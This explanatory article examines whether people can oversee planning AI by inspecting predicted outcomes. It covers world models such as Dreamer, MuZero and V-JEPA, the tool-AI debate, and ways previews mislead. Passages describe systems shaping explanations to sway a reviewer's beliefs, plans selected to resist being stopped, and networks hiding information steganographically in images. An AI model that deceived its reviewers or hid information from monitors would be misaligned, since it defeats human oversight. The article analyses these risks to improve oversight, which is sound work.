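# Human inspection of predicted consequences in model-based planning

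## Planning with a learned model, and what a reviewer can look at

In model-based planning, an artificial agent chooses actions by first predicting what each option would lead to. The agent has a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action, and a planner, which compares those predictions and selects an action. Engineers build robots, driving systems and game-playing programs this way. Because the predictions exist before the agent acts, a person could in principle oversee the agent by inspecting them and approving or rejecting the plan in advance. That person is the reviewer, and the preview is whatever the reviewer sees of the plan or its predicted outcome, whether video, map or text.

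Writers on AI safety argued over this kind of oversight in 2011 and 2012, with route-finding software as their main example. Most of the neural world models that now make the question practical came later. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the idea of a predictive module to early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, and its revival in deep learning to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber. Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train inside a simulation generated by its own networks.

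### From observation to action

The observation o is the sensor data at a given moment, such as a camera image. An encoder compresses o, along with a record of earlier observations and actions, into a latent state s, a vector of numbers that represents the situation. Given s and an action a, the world model returns ŝ, a prediction of the next state. Some designs also include a decoder d, which turns a latent state into an image, text or another form that a person can read, so d(ŝ) is a readable version of the prediction.

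The predicted observation is the model's forecast of what the sensors will show. The predicted state is its forecast of what will be true in the world, whether or not any sensor shows it. The two agree for a glass in plain view of a working camera. They differ when something interferes with the camera but leaves the glass alone, as in the SmartVault, a thought experiment about a guarded diamond. The vector ŝ may carry information about both, and a person can't tell from its format which numbers concern the sensors and which concern the world.

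Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the generic procedure for imagining a future. He keeps the word "trajectory" for a sequence of real events and "rollout" for a sequence that the model generates. A planner wraps that procedure in a loop:

1. Encode the current observation as s₀.
2. Propose several candidate action sequences a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, up to some horizon.
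3. For each candidate, feed s₀ and a₀ into the world model to get ŝ₁, feed ŝ₁ and a₁ back in to get ŝ₂, and continue to the horizon. The result is one rollout.
4. Score each rollout by adding up the rewards that a further network predicts along it: J = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, take a new observation, and start again.

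Many world models are stochastic. In these, step 3 draws each ŝ from a probability distribution, so the same actions can produce different rollouts, and the planner averages over several of them.

Take a household robot that has to carry a glass of water to a table and can get there past a bookshelf, around a sofa or across a rug. Its designers have set the reward at 20 points for arriving, minus 1 for each step and minus 15 for a spill. Ignoring the discount, the comparison might come out like this:

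| Route | Steps | What the rollouts contain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the bookshelf | 5 | No spill; the robot's elbow knocks a vase off the shelf | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Around the sofa | 8 | No spill | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Across the rug | 6 | A spill in four rollouts out of ten | 20 − 6 − 0.4 × 15 = 8 |

The planner picks the bookshelf. The model predicted that the vase would fall, but this doesn't lower the plan's score because nobody thought to include vases in the reward. A reviewer who saw only the scores would approve the plan, but probably wouldn't if they also saw the rollout. This is the main reason to look at predicted consequences as well as the scores computed from them.

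Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. Zidan and colleagues describe PETS, which runs it on learned dynamics, and PlaNet and TD-MPC, which also search for actions in a learned model while they act. Tree search, the usual choice in games, differs mainly in how it proposes candidates. It grows a tree of possible moves and spends more computation on the branches that look promising. MuZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches this way with a model that has no decoder.

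A reviewer who approves the route around the sofa has looked at a forecast of eight actions, but the loop commits the robot to only one of them before replanning in step 5.

### Agents that plan before they act, and agents that planned in training

Some agents that have a world model don't plan when they act. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, in which the agent uses the model to improve its behavior while it interacts with the environment, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself between interactions. The well-known Dreamer family of agents uses background planning. During training, Dreamer generates rollouts and adjusts a policy, a network that maps states to actions, until the policy does well in them. Afterwards the policy can run alone. A robot like this would turn toward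 the bookshelf without having compared three routes, so there would be no scores or rejected alternatives to show a reviewer.

Oh's rollout procedure takes its actions from a policy, so an engineer could still produce a preview by starting from the present state, letting the policy choose actions inside the model, and decoding the result. This forecast of the policy's behavior may be useful, but the policy would have acted the same way without it. In decision-time planning, the rollout is part of what causes the action, so changing the prediction may change the planner's choice.

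Even this side forecast requires a model that someone can query. Oh distinguishes explicit world models, which provide a transition function for simulation, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is part of a policy or learned representation and cannot be used directly for simulation. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, usually reserve the term decision-time planning for agents that consult an explicit model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this convention but does not require an explicit model in its own definition.

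Planning at the moment of action, or decision-time planning, need not reduce performance. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with background planning in domains that call for fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse in the classical versions of both, but in the modern versions it could match or beat background planning, both when the agent learned its model as it went and when it had to transfer to new tasks. The comparison covered only the agent's own computation, not pauses for human review at every replanning step.

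### The tool AI debate

The hope that people might supervise a powerful system by reading its predictions became concrete in an exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Holden Karnofsky was a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Karnofsky suggested that a computer that could calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report its results and let people decide and act. He compared it to Google Maps, which proposes a route, draws it and lets the user change the constraints, but does not drive the car.

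Karnofsky's sketch in code follows the planning loop but replaces the last step. A prediction function computes the outcome of each possible action, a utility function scores the outcomes, and a report function displays the highest-scoring action in parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions. When Karnofsky asked which function would concern him, Tallinn named the prediction function. Tallinn also pointed out that a short "master" program could turn the system into an agent by carrying out the highest-scoring action, and that competing groups would feel pressure to cut the time their system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky granted that the conversion was probably easy, but he feared misuse, since such a system would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted.

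In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of AGI. One part, which also circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasted "tool" AI with "agent" AI. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's probable intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky argued that a tool is safer because it doesn't display its results in a way meant to maximize anything. It might score options badly and rank the wrong one first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately mislead the user. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which takes the opposing view, credits him with introducing the idea but acknowledges that others had probably proposed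 it before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, counted four components whose workings Karnofsky had left unexplained: one that grasps what the user wants, a world model, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a function that explains the result. The explaining was no small matter. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full answer to "why?" is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people cannot confirm by reading that the protein will fold as stated. (A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but that is a different check from reading a preview.)

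Suppose the designers then require plans that people can understand. The system now has to choose explanations by their effect on somebody's beliefs, which is also optimization. Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports with near certainty that death is unavoidable and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

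The risk of a misleading description depends on how the system selects what it displays. If the planner ranks plans by the effects they would have if carried out, and a fixed routine describes the winner, nothing in the procedure favors a misleading description. If the ranking also accounts for how the reviewer will react, a harmful plan with a reassuring description can rank first. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Karnofsky proposed a program of the first kind, which would print its policy by a fixed algorithm and answer questions about the policy's effect on whatever the user names. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, implement the policy by other means, and automate more only after many successful rounds.

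Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed routine could do this, because any description of effects has to leave out nearly everything. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music may describe both plans in the same words, and a program that lists every effect would never finish. The robot example has the same problem. The description "the robot delivers the water in five steps" is accurate but useless to a reviewer, because it omits the vase.

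Karnofsky replied that ordinary software regularly overcomes such obstacles. He could not make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the route map let him understand its predictions. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were far harder to explain. Learned world models look more like the Netflix entry, because nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a latent state the way people have named the roads and junctions in Google Maps. If a world model has a decoder, though, a reviewer can inspect its reconstructions and imagined trajectories. Zidan and colleagues count this among its advantages over a model-free policy, a network that maps observations to actions and is trained without an explicit world model.

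In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong observed that the best plan from a very capable system would look more like a long series of commands to type than an instruction such as "cure all diseases". People would depend on a summary to learn what the commands did, so summarizing was "nearly the entirety of the problem". They could not choose good summary criteria just by comparing summaries, because they would not know the underlying plans. Practice on toy problems and spot-checks would help somewhat. Armstrong added that a plan people would abandon halfway is inefficient, so the search would favor plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

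Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea of a preview to systems that act. Bostrom distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue broad aims on their own. He suggested that a genie or a sovereign might have a preview function that describes what it will do before it acts. A planning robot with a screen and an approval button is a very limited form of genie with this function.

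Katja Grace (2014), who ran an online reading group on the book, raised doubts in *Superintelligence 15*. She argued that a preview of a large and complicated future must be a drastic summary, and that a system with a mistaken picture of human values may not be able to pick out the details people would object to. The preview helps in the intermediate case, where the system has information that some feature might bother people but cannot determine whether it would. She also listed drawbacks: a person has to be there to consent, waiting may be slow, and systems under close oversight may lose out to systems without it.

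Her objection is strongest for long and abstract plans. It is weaker for a robot crossing a room, because a video of the predicted route can show the vase falling even if nothing in the software marks vases as important.

### Four conditions for a useful review

For a review to be reliable, the model has to predict the plan's consequences correctly, the preview has to show that prediction accurately, the reviewer has to judge the preview correctly, and the agent has to do what the preview showed. A single failure can make an approval worthless. If each condition held for 95 plans in 100, and failures were independent, all four would hold for about 81.

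Tallinn's worry about the prediction function is about whether its predictions match the world. If the model places the vase ten centimeters too far back, the bookshelf route looks clear to both the planner and the reviewer. Planning also skews which errors reach the reviewer, because a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan out of hundreds tends to pick one that the model overrates. Zidan and colleagues describe model bias, in which long rollouts drift away from the real environment and optimization exploits the mistakes.

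A preview can misrepresent a good prediction. The decoder may blur the vase into the shelf, or a caption may omit it. Showing only one rollout can also mislead the reviewer. The rug route ends in a spill in four out of ten rollouts, so a preview that plays one at random has a 60 percent chance of showing a dry floor.

The reviewer then has to notice the vase, understand that it will fall, and know whether anyone in the house would mind. Review fails at this step in Yudkowsky's protein example and Armstrong's example of typed commands, because the person may see an accurate preview and still be unable to tell a good outcome from a bad one.

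Whether actions match the preview is hardly an issue for Karnofsky's tool, because people carry out the plan themselves. It is an issue for an agent that carries out its own plans, like Bostrom's genie, and replanning makes it harder to handle. The robot may compute a new best route several times between approval and arrival, and the latest one may run past the bookshelf. Forbidding all deviation would be worse, because the robot would then keep to its approved path even if a child stepped in front of it. Somebody has to decide in advance how far the agent may depart from what the reviewer saw before it must stop and ask again.

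## Turning an imagined future into pictures or text

A reviewer of the household robot's plans sees a predicted state only after a network has turned it into an image or a sentence. How engineers train that network affects which details the reviewer sees.

### How Dreamer draws a predicted future

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained the first Dreamer agent on 20 simulated control tasks, using camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its world model learns from recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. For each moment t in a recording, training goes like this:

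1. The encoder combines the image oₜ with the previous state and action and outputs the latent state sₜ.
2. The latent dynamics predict that state from the previous state and action alone, without the image.
3. The decoder draws an image from sₜ, and another network estimates the reward rₜ from it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts all of these networks together to lower a single loss.

Written out for one moment, the loss is

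L = −ln q(oₜ | sₜ) − ln q(rₜ | sₜ) + β · KL( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

The term −ln q(oₜ | sₜ) is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives a high probability to the image the camera recorded. If the decoder predicts each pixel's brightness with a fixed margin of error, minimizing this term also minimizes the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded pixels. The reward term works the same way. The KL term measures how far the state inferred with the image is from the state predicted without it, and β sets the weight of this term.

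To render a rollout, Hafner and colleagues gave the encoder the first five images of a recording not used in training. The dynamics model then predicted the next 45 steps with only the actions as further input, and the decoder drew one frame from each predicted state. These frames never go back into the model, so drawing them doesn't change the latent states that follow.

Training a decoder helps shape the model's hidden state. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, explains that the pixel loss forces all information about the observations through that state. If the state omits a vase, for example, the decoder draws a less accurate picture of the shelf. In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, agents trained with pixel reconstruction did best on most tasks. A contrastive method, which trains the model to match states with their images instead of drawing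 them, solved about half of the tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough.

Dreamer 2 changed the latent state from continuous numbers to a set of categories. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), handles more than 150 tasks with one configuration. Dreamer 4, the latest version listed on Danijar Hafner's website, changes the design more. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train the encoder and decoder on their own, mostly on video of people playing Minecraft. The loss is the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times LPIPS, which measures the difference between two images using a pretrained vision network. They then freeze both parts and train a separate dynamics network on the latent states. To produce a frame, this network refines random noise into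 a latent state in four passes, and the decoder converts that state into an image. The model generates 21 frames a second on one H100 graphics processor, about the speed of the game.

None of these agents learns its behavior from the drawn frames. In Dreamer 3, the actor (the network that chooses actions) and the critic (which estimates future reward) learn only from sequences of latent states. Dreamer 4 also trains its policy on latent states, and its designers decoded the imagined sequences "for visualization". PlaNet learns the same kind of world model as the first Dreamer. Unlike the Dreamer agents, it plans while it acts, but it also scores latent states.

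This matters for review because the decoder and the planner both take the same vector as input, but no term in the loss makes them use the same information from it. A number that encodes the vase's position could affect the planner's choice without affecting the decoder's output. The decoder is also trained on states encoded from real images, but a preview uses it on predicted states, which may be unlike any in its training data.

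### Agents that read their own pictures

Some world models predict images directly, and an agent can use those images to decide what to do. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) presents one such system, Agima. A single network with 14 billion parameters reads and writes both text and images, and serves as both policy and world model.

One of Agima's test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agima writes a move, generates an image of the board after that move, reads the image, and writes the next move. It can follow a single line of play, test an alternative at one step and reject it, or compare two complete plans before acting. It learned this from example traces that alternate moves and board images, with a word-prediction loss on the text and a squared-error loss on the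 images.

After training on puzzles with two boxes, Agima solved 40 percent of puzzles with four boxes while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version trained to output moves without images solved 2 percent. The researchers replaced the images while the agent was planning to test whether they guided its moves. The success rates below also cover PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place.

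| Images that Agima read while planning | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Blank gray images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The latest real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Correct images of each outcome | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Hiding Agima's images ruins its play, so a reviewer who looks at them sees something that helps cause its actions. Hiding Dreamer's frames, by contrast, would not change its behavior.

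In a later stage, the researchers trained Agima by reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. Before this stage, the first plan had failed in 32 percent of the cases where the agent generated a second one. After this stage, it had failed in 100 percent of them, so the text in the trace gives a reviewer a fairly good idea of why the agent abandoned a plan.

Images are slow to generate, though. *DreamAvoid* (2026), which uses short predicted videos to steer robots away from failures, reports that generating a 13-frame video takes about two seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card, even with a version of the video model trained to be faster.

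### Predicted futures in words

Text suits agents that operate computers, because a sentence such as "the file will be deleted" describes a consequence better than a screenshot does. WebDreamer, a system by Gu and colleagues, has a language model predict what each candidate action would change on the screen. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) reruns it with three candidate actions at each decision. For each candidate, the language model writes three independent simulations, which can each run for several steps. Each simulation is then rated ten times using another prompt, with 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest average. Because the predictions are already text, a reviewer can read the same words that the scoring step used.

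A robot's world model predicts latent states, so putting its predictions into words requires an added component. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built one in *From Foresight to Forethought* for a robot arm that picks up a cup, a bag of chips or a fork. Their system, FOREWARN, draws 100 action plans from the robot's existing policy and groups them into six. A Dreamer 3 world model predicts 64 latent states for each plan, and the system keeps 16 of them. A small layer converts these states into the input format of Llama 3.2, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), so they can take the place of images. Llama writes a sentence about each plan, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", then picks the plan whose description best fits the instruction.

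Llama could not read latent states at first. The researchers wrote descriptions of recorded robot movements by hand and fine-tuned the model on them, leaving the world model unchanged. They then compared its descriptions with what the robot actually did in the cup and bag tasks:

| What the language model received | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Predicted latent states (FOREWARN) | 82% |
| Latent states encoded from what really happened | 85% |
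| Decoded images of the prediction, read by GPT-4o | 35% |
| Real images of what happened, read by GPT-4o | 52% |
| The planned movements as text, without a world model | 37% |

The gap between 82 and 35 percent is an unreliable measure of how much more latent states hold than decoded pictures, because the researchers fine-tuned Llama for this job but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did poorly with real images, which involved no decoder. Its fall from 52 percent with real images to 35 percent with predicted ones is a better guide to what the predicted images lost. Prediction errors may account for some of that fall, but they lowered the fine-tuned model's score by only three points, so decoding the predictions into images probably accounts for much of it.

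With FOREWARN choosing among the plans, success rose from 30 to 80 percent for the cup, from 20 to 70 for the bag and from 10 to 70 for the fork. Wu and colleagues then told the robot that the cup's handle was covered with oil, which made the rim the better place to hold it, and FOREWARN still succeeded 80 percent of the time. A classifier trained to label latent states as success or failure had matched FOREWARN on the original instruction, but it fell to zero on the new one because its criterion for success was fixed. Whoever reads a description can judge the outcome it describes, and a person could read the six sentences as easily as Llama can. Predicting the states took 0.1 seconds, writing the descriptions took 1.3 and choosing a plan took 2.3.

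However, nearly one in five descriptions was wrong, and the wrong ones read as smoothly as the rest. The descriptions also cover only what the researchers wrote about in their examples, mainly how the gripper makes contact with the object. A model trained on those examples was not trained to mention a vase on a nearby shelf. In the tool AI debate, Yudkowsky made the same objection to fixed reporting routines.

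### How a decoder misleads

A squared-error loss counts every pixel equally, so it gives little weight to small objects, even important ones. A ball 4 pixels wide and 4 pixels high in a 96-by-96 frame fills 16 of 9,216 pixels, or 0.17 percent. If c is the difference in brightness between ball and background, leaving the ball out adds 16c² to the loss. Getting every pixel in the frame wrong by c/24 adds the same amount, since 9,216 × (c/24)² = 16c². Training will therefore give up the ball for a slight improvement in the background. Zenke Lab's *New paper*, which announces a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, makes the related criticism that reconstructing images can bias a model toward rich visual detail that is irrelevant to the task.

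In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the world models of five agents, including Dreamer 3, each with a separate controller trained on the real game. The ball disappeared in Dreamer 3's rollout, a paddle disappeared in another model's, and the ball reversed direction for no reason in a third. The rollouts looked consistent when the agents' own policies drove the models, so a demonstration by the agent itself would have hidden these faults.

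Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball received too little training signal. They marked the ball's pixels in the training images and added a separate loss averaged over only those pixels, so the ball's small size no longer weakened its signal. The ball then stayed visible and bounced plausibly in Dreamer 3's rollouts. They also trained new policies entirely on the models' images. For four of the five models, the extra loss raised these policies' scores in the real game by 6 to 12 points, on a scale from −21 to 21. The fifth model did not improve, because its main fault was a poor response to actions. The remedy also requires someone to identify the important object beforehand, and the household robot's designers had not considered the vase.

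When a ball is missing from the decoded image, a reviewer can't tell from the image alone whether the decoder failed to draw it or the latent state has lost it. In the second case, the planner is working without the ball too.

Squared error also favors averages. On the rug route, four of ten rollouts end in a spill. Suppose a pixel should be 1 if there is a puddle and 0 if the floor is dry. If the decoder's input doesn't determine which, drawing the pixel with brightness y gives an expected error of 0.4(1 − y)² + 0.6y², which is lowest at y = 0.4. The best picture by this measure is a faint puddle, which is not a possible outcome. Dreamer's stochastic world model reduces the problem because one rollout can contain a spill and another a dry floor. The picture is still blurred wherever the latent state doesn't determine the outcome.

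Generative models avoid the blur by producing a sharp, typical image. This can be worse for a reviewer, because a faint puddle is at least a sign of uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside several Minecraft world models. In Oasis, an older model, the player placed a few blocks and the model quickly added large structures that nobody had built, which the researchers call "autocompletion". Dreamer 4 did much better, but items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. When a whole world model adds a wall, the prediction itself is wrong, and convincing video makes the error harder to catch. If the decoder alone adds an upright vase because shelves usually have upright vases, the reviewer would approve the plan even though the planner may have correctly predicted that the vase would fall.

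An image can also carry information that people can't see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a pair of networks, one turning aerial photographs into street maps and the other turning the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the pair for reproducing the original photograph. The second network reproduced black dots on a white roof in exactly their original positions, even though the roof looked solid gray in the map. The first network had learned to encode such details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

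Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by boosting local contrast, which revealed variation in areas that looked empty. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. They could also add an imperceptible signal to nearly any map that made the second network produce a photograph they chose.

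The hidden pattern arose because a second network took the image as input and training rewarded what that network could recover from it. No such network takes the output of Dreamer's decoder, so training doesn't encourage the decoder to hide information. Agima does take its own images as input, so they could contain a hidden code. But its reinforcement learning applied no direct loss to the images, and it played at least as well with correct images, which contain no code from the model. These facts suggest that it wasn't relying on one. There would be less reason for confidence if training rewarded the images themselves for leading to success.

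### Testing a decoder

The simplest test uses real images kept out of training. Encoding and decoding such an image, with no prediction in between, isolates what the encoder and decoder lose. Comparing a predicted frame with the frame later recorded also includes errors in the predicted dynamics. Hafner and colleagues made this second comparison for Dreamer 4, giving it 320 frames of unseen video and scoring its predictions of the next 16. They used PSNR, which is computed from the squared error, and SSIM, which compares local structure.

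The result can depend on the choice of score. In one experiment, the model received the players' actions for only 100 of about 2,500 hours of video. On a scale where 0 percent is a model trained with no actions and 100 percent is one trained with all of them, it reached 85 percent by PSNR and 100 percent by SSIM. Like the pixel loss, PSNR gives little weight to small objects. A frame that is perfect except for a missing 4-by-4 ball scores at least 27.6 decibels, the same as a frame with every pixel off by a twenty-fourth of the full brightness range. Lu and colleagues' region loss could also serve as a score, since it would register the missing ball at full strength.

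People can also test the pictures by acting in them. In the Minecraft study, the player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 tasks inside Dreamer 4, compared with 5 inside the larger version of Oasis. Playing this way reveals objects that vanish or don't respond to the controls, even when each frame looks fine on its own.

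Another test is to change one fact and check whether the decoded picture changes with it. A tester photographs the shelf with the vase upright and then on its side, encodes both photographs, and decodes the two latent states. The decoded pictures should differ only at the vase. If the latent states differ but the pictures don't, the decoder is dropping the fact. Chu and colleagues did something similar by editing a tree into a photograph in two different places. They added both resulting changes to one map, and the reconstruction contained both trees.

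For oversight, the tester should also run the planner's reward predictor on each edited state. A computer can search for small changes to a latent state that alter the predicted reward a lot but leave the decoded picture almost the same. In each such case, the planner would act on something the reviewer cannot see.

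## World models that never predict an image

All of these tests need a decoder, and several successful world models don't have one. These models learn to predict rewards or latent states, not images. An engineer who wants a preview can add a decoder during or after training, but it can only show what the latent state contains.

### MuZero's three networks

MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without any knowledge of their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built its model from three networks:

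- The representation network h turns recent observations into a first latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction network f takes a latent state and returns a policy p, which gives each possible next action a probability, and a value v, the total discounted reward expected from that point on: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

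To choose a move, MuZero runs h once on the real position and then builds a search tree using only g and f. It runs 800 simulated lines of play per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

Training starts from a segment of a recorded game. The network h encodes the first position, g predicts K = 5 steps ahead from the recorded actions, and the training algorithm adjusts all three networks to lower the loss

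L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the actual reward from the game. In board games z is the final result, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The target π is the policy produced by the tree search, so f learns to predict that policy without searching. The last term keeps the network weights θ small.

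No term in MuZero's training loss involves an image or the true state of the game. Its latent states are "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues count this as an advantage because the model has much less information to maintain. Leaving out images evidently didn't hurt MuZero's play, since it matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on Atari.

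### Value equivalence and the broken vase

MuZero has a value-equivalent model, one trained only to predict rewards, values and good actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. It relies on the Bellman operator, which revises an estimate of value by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state,

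T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is an action drawn from π and S′ is the state that follows it. The real environment determines T_π. Using a learned model's rewards and transitions in the same formula gives T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

A value-equivalent model can still be wrong about anything that doesn't change these quantities. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model's limited capacity should go to what the planner will use. In their experiments on three small tasks, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, with the largest advantage for the smallest models.

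Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that qualify, and with enough of both only the true model remains. Real agents use far too few for that. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers a state with two parts, x and y, where the value of every policy depends only on x. A model can then give y arbitrary dynamics without affecting planning performance. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error in predicting the values of policies.

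For the household robot, x could be the position of the robot and its glass, and y the condition of the vase. Suppose the robot's elbow reaches the vase on the third of the five steps past the bookshelf. Whether the vase falls or stays standing, the reward for that step is −1, the remaining value is 20 − 2 = 18, and the best next action is to keep moving toward the table. Every target in MuZero's loss is the same for both outcomes, so the model may give them the same latent state.

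If two outcomes are encoded as the same vector, no decoder can distinguish them, however large it is or however long it is trained, because it returns the same picture, or the same distribution over pictures, for both. A decoder trained on squared error would blend the two outcomes, as with the faint puddle on the rug, and a generative one would usually produce whichever was more common.

More experience of the task wouldn't help much either. Suppose the robot can be in 100 places and the vase in two conditions, which makes 200 states. Identifying the true model by value equivalence requires 200 linearly independent functions, but at most 100 functions that ignore the vase can be linearly independent.

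The model may still represent the vase, because the camera image includes it and nothing in training removes it from the output of h. If the pieces landed in the robot's way and added a step to its path, the value would change and the model would have to represent them. But value equivalence only guarantees information that affects the reward, which the planner already takes into account, while people review predicted outcomes mainly to catch what the reward leaves out.

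### Predicting representations

Joint-embedding models predict the latent state that an encoder will produce from a future image, and they need neither rewards nor pixels as targets. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained one prominent example, Meta's V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, patches of a video are hidden, and a predictor estimates the encoder's vectors for them. The loss is the absolute difference between those estimates and vectors from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

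The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, that also takes a robot's actions as input. After training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan for robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms picked up and placed objects to match a photograph of the goal.

LeWorldModel, a much smaller system by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trains the encoder and predictor together. Its loss has two terms:

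L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term compares the predicted latent state ẑ with the encoded one z. If training used only this term, the encoder could give every image the same vector, and the predictor would always be right without learning anything useful. Researchers call this collapse. The second term prevents it by pushing the latent states toward a distribution that is bell-shaped in every direction. To plan, the system encodes a goal image as z_g and searches for actions that minimize ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the last predicted state ẑ_H and the goal.

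Developers give two main reasons for dropping reconstruction. One is that a pixel loss trains a model to reproduce details nobody can predict, such as Assran and colleagues' examples of the exact location of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree. The other is speed. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning with V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning by generating pixels. Dropping reconstruction doesn't always improve performance, though, as the first Dreamer experiments showed.

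The three kinds of training put different information at risk:

| Objective | Example | What lowers the loss | What the latent state may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Dreamer | Drawing the observed image | Objects that cover few pixels |
| Value equivalence | MuZero | Predicting rewards, values and the search's choices | Anything that doesn't affect these, however large |
| Joint embedding | V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel | Predicting the encoder's own output | Details that are hard to predict, and whatever the encoder ignores |

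Joint-embedding training favors keeping the vase more than MuZero's training does, because the vase is visible and usually stays where it is. But the encoder also produces the prediction target, so if it ignores the vase, the vase is missing from both sides of the comparison and the loss is no higher. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that latent prediction alone doesn't explicitly encourage a model to keep the information a robot needs. They added one loss term that makes changes in the latent state informative about the action that caused them, and another that ties latent states to physical configuration and motion. Adding the physical term improved planning on all four of their test tasks, but it would help a model keep the vase only if someone had included the vase in the physical measurements.

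LeWorldModel's predictor returns a single vector even when the outcome depends on chance. For the rug route, squared error therefore again favors an average, this time of the wet and dry latent states, and that average may not correspond to any real scene. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a probabilistic variant of the joint-embedding design, but researchers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

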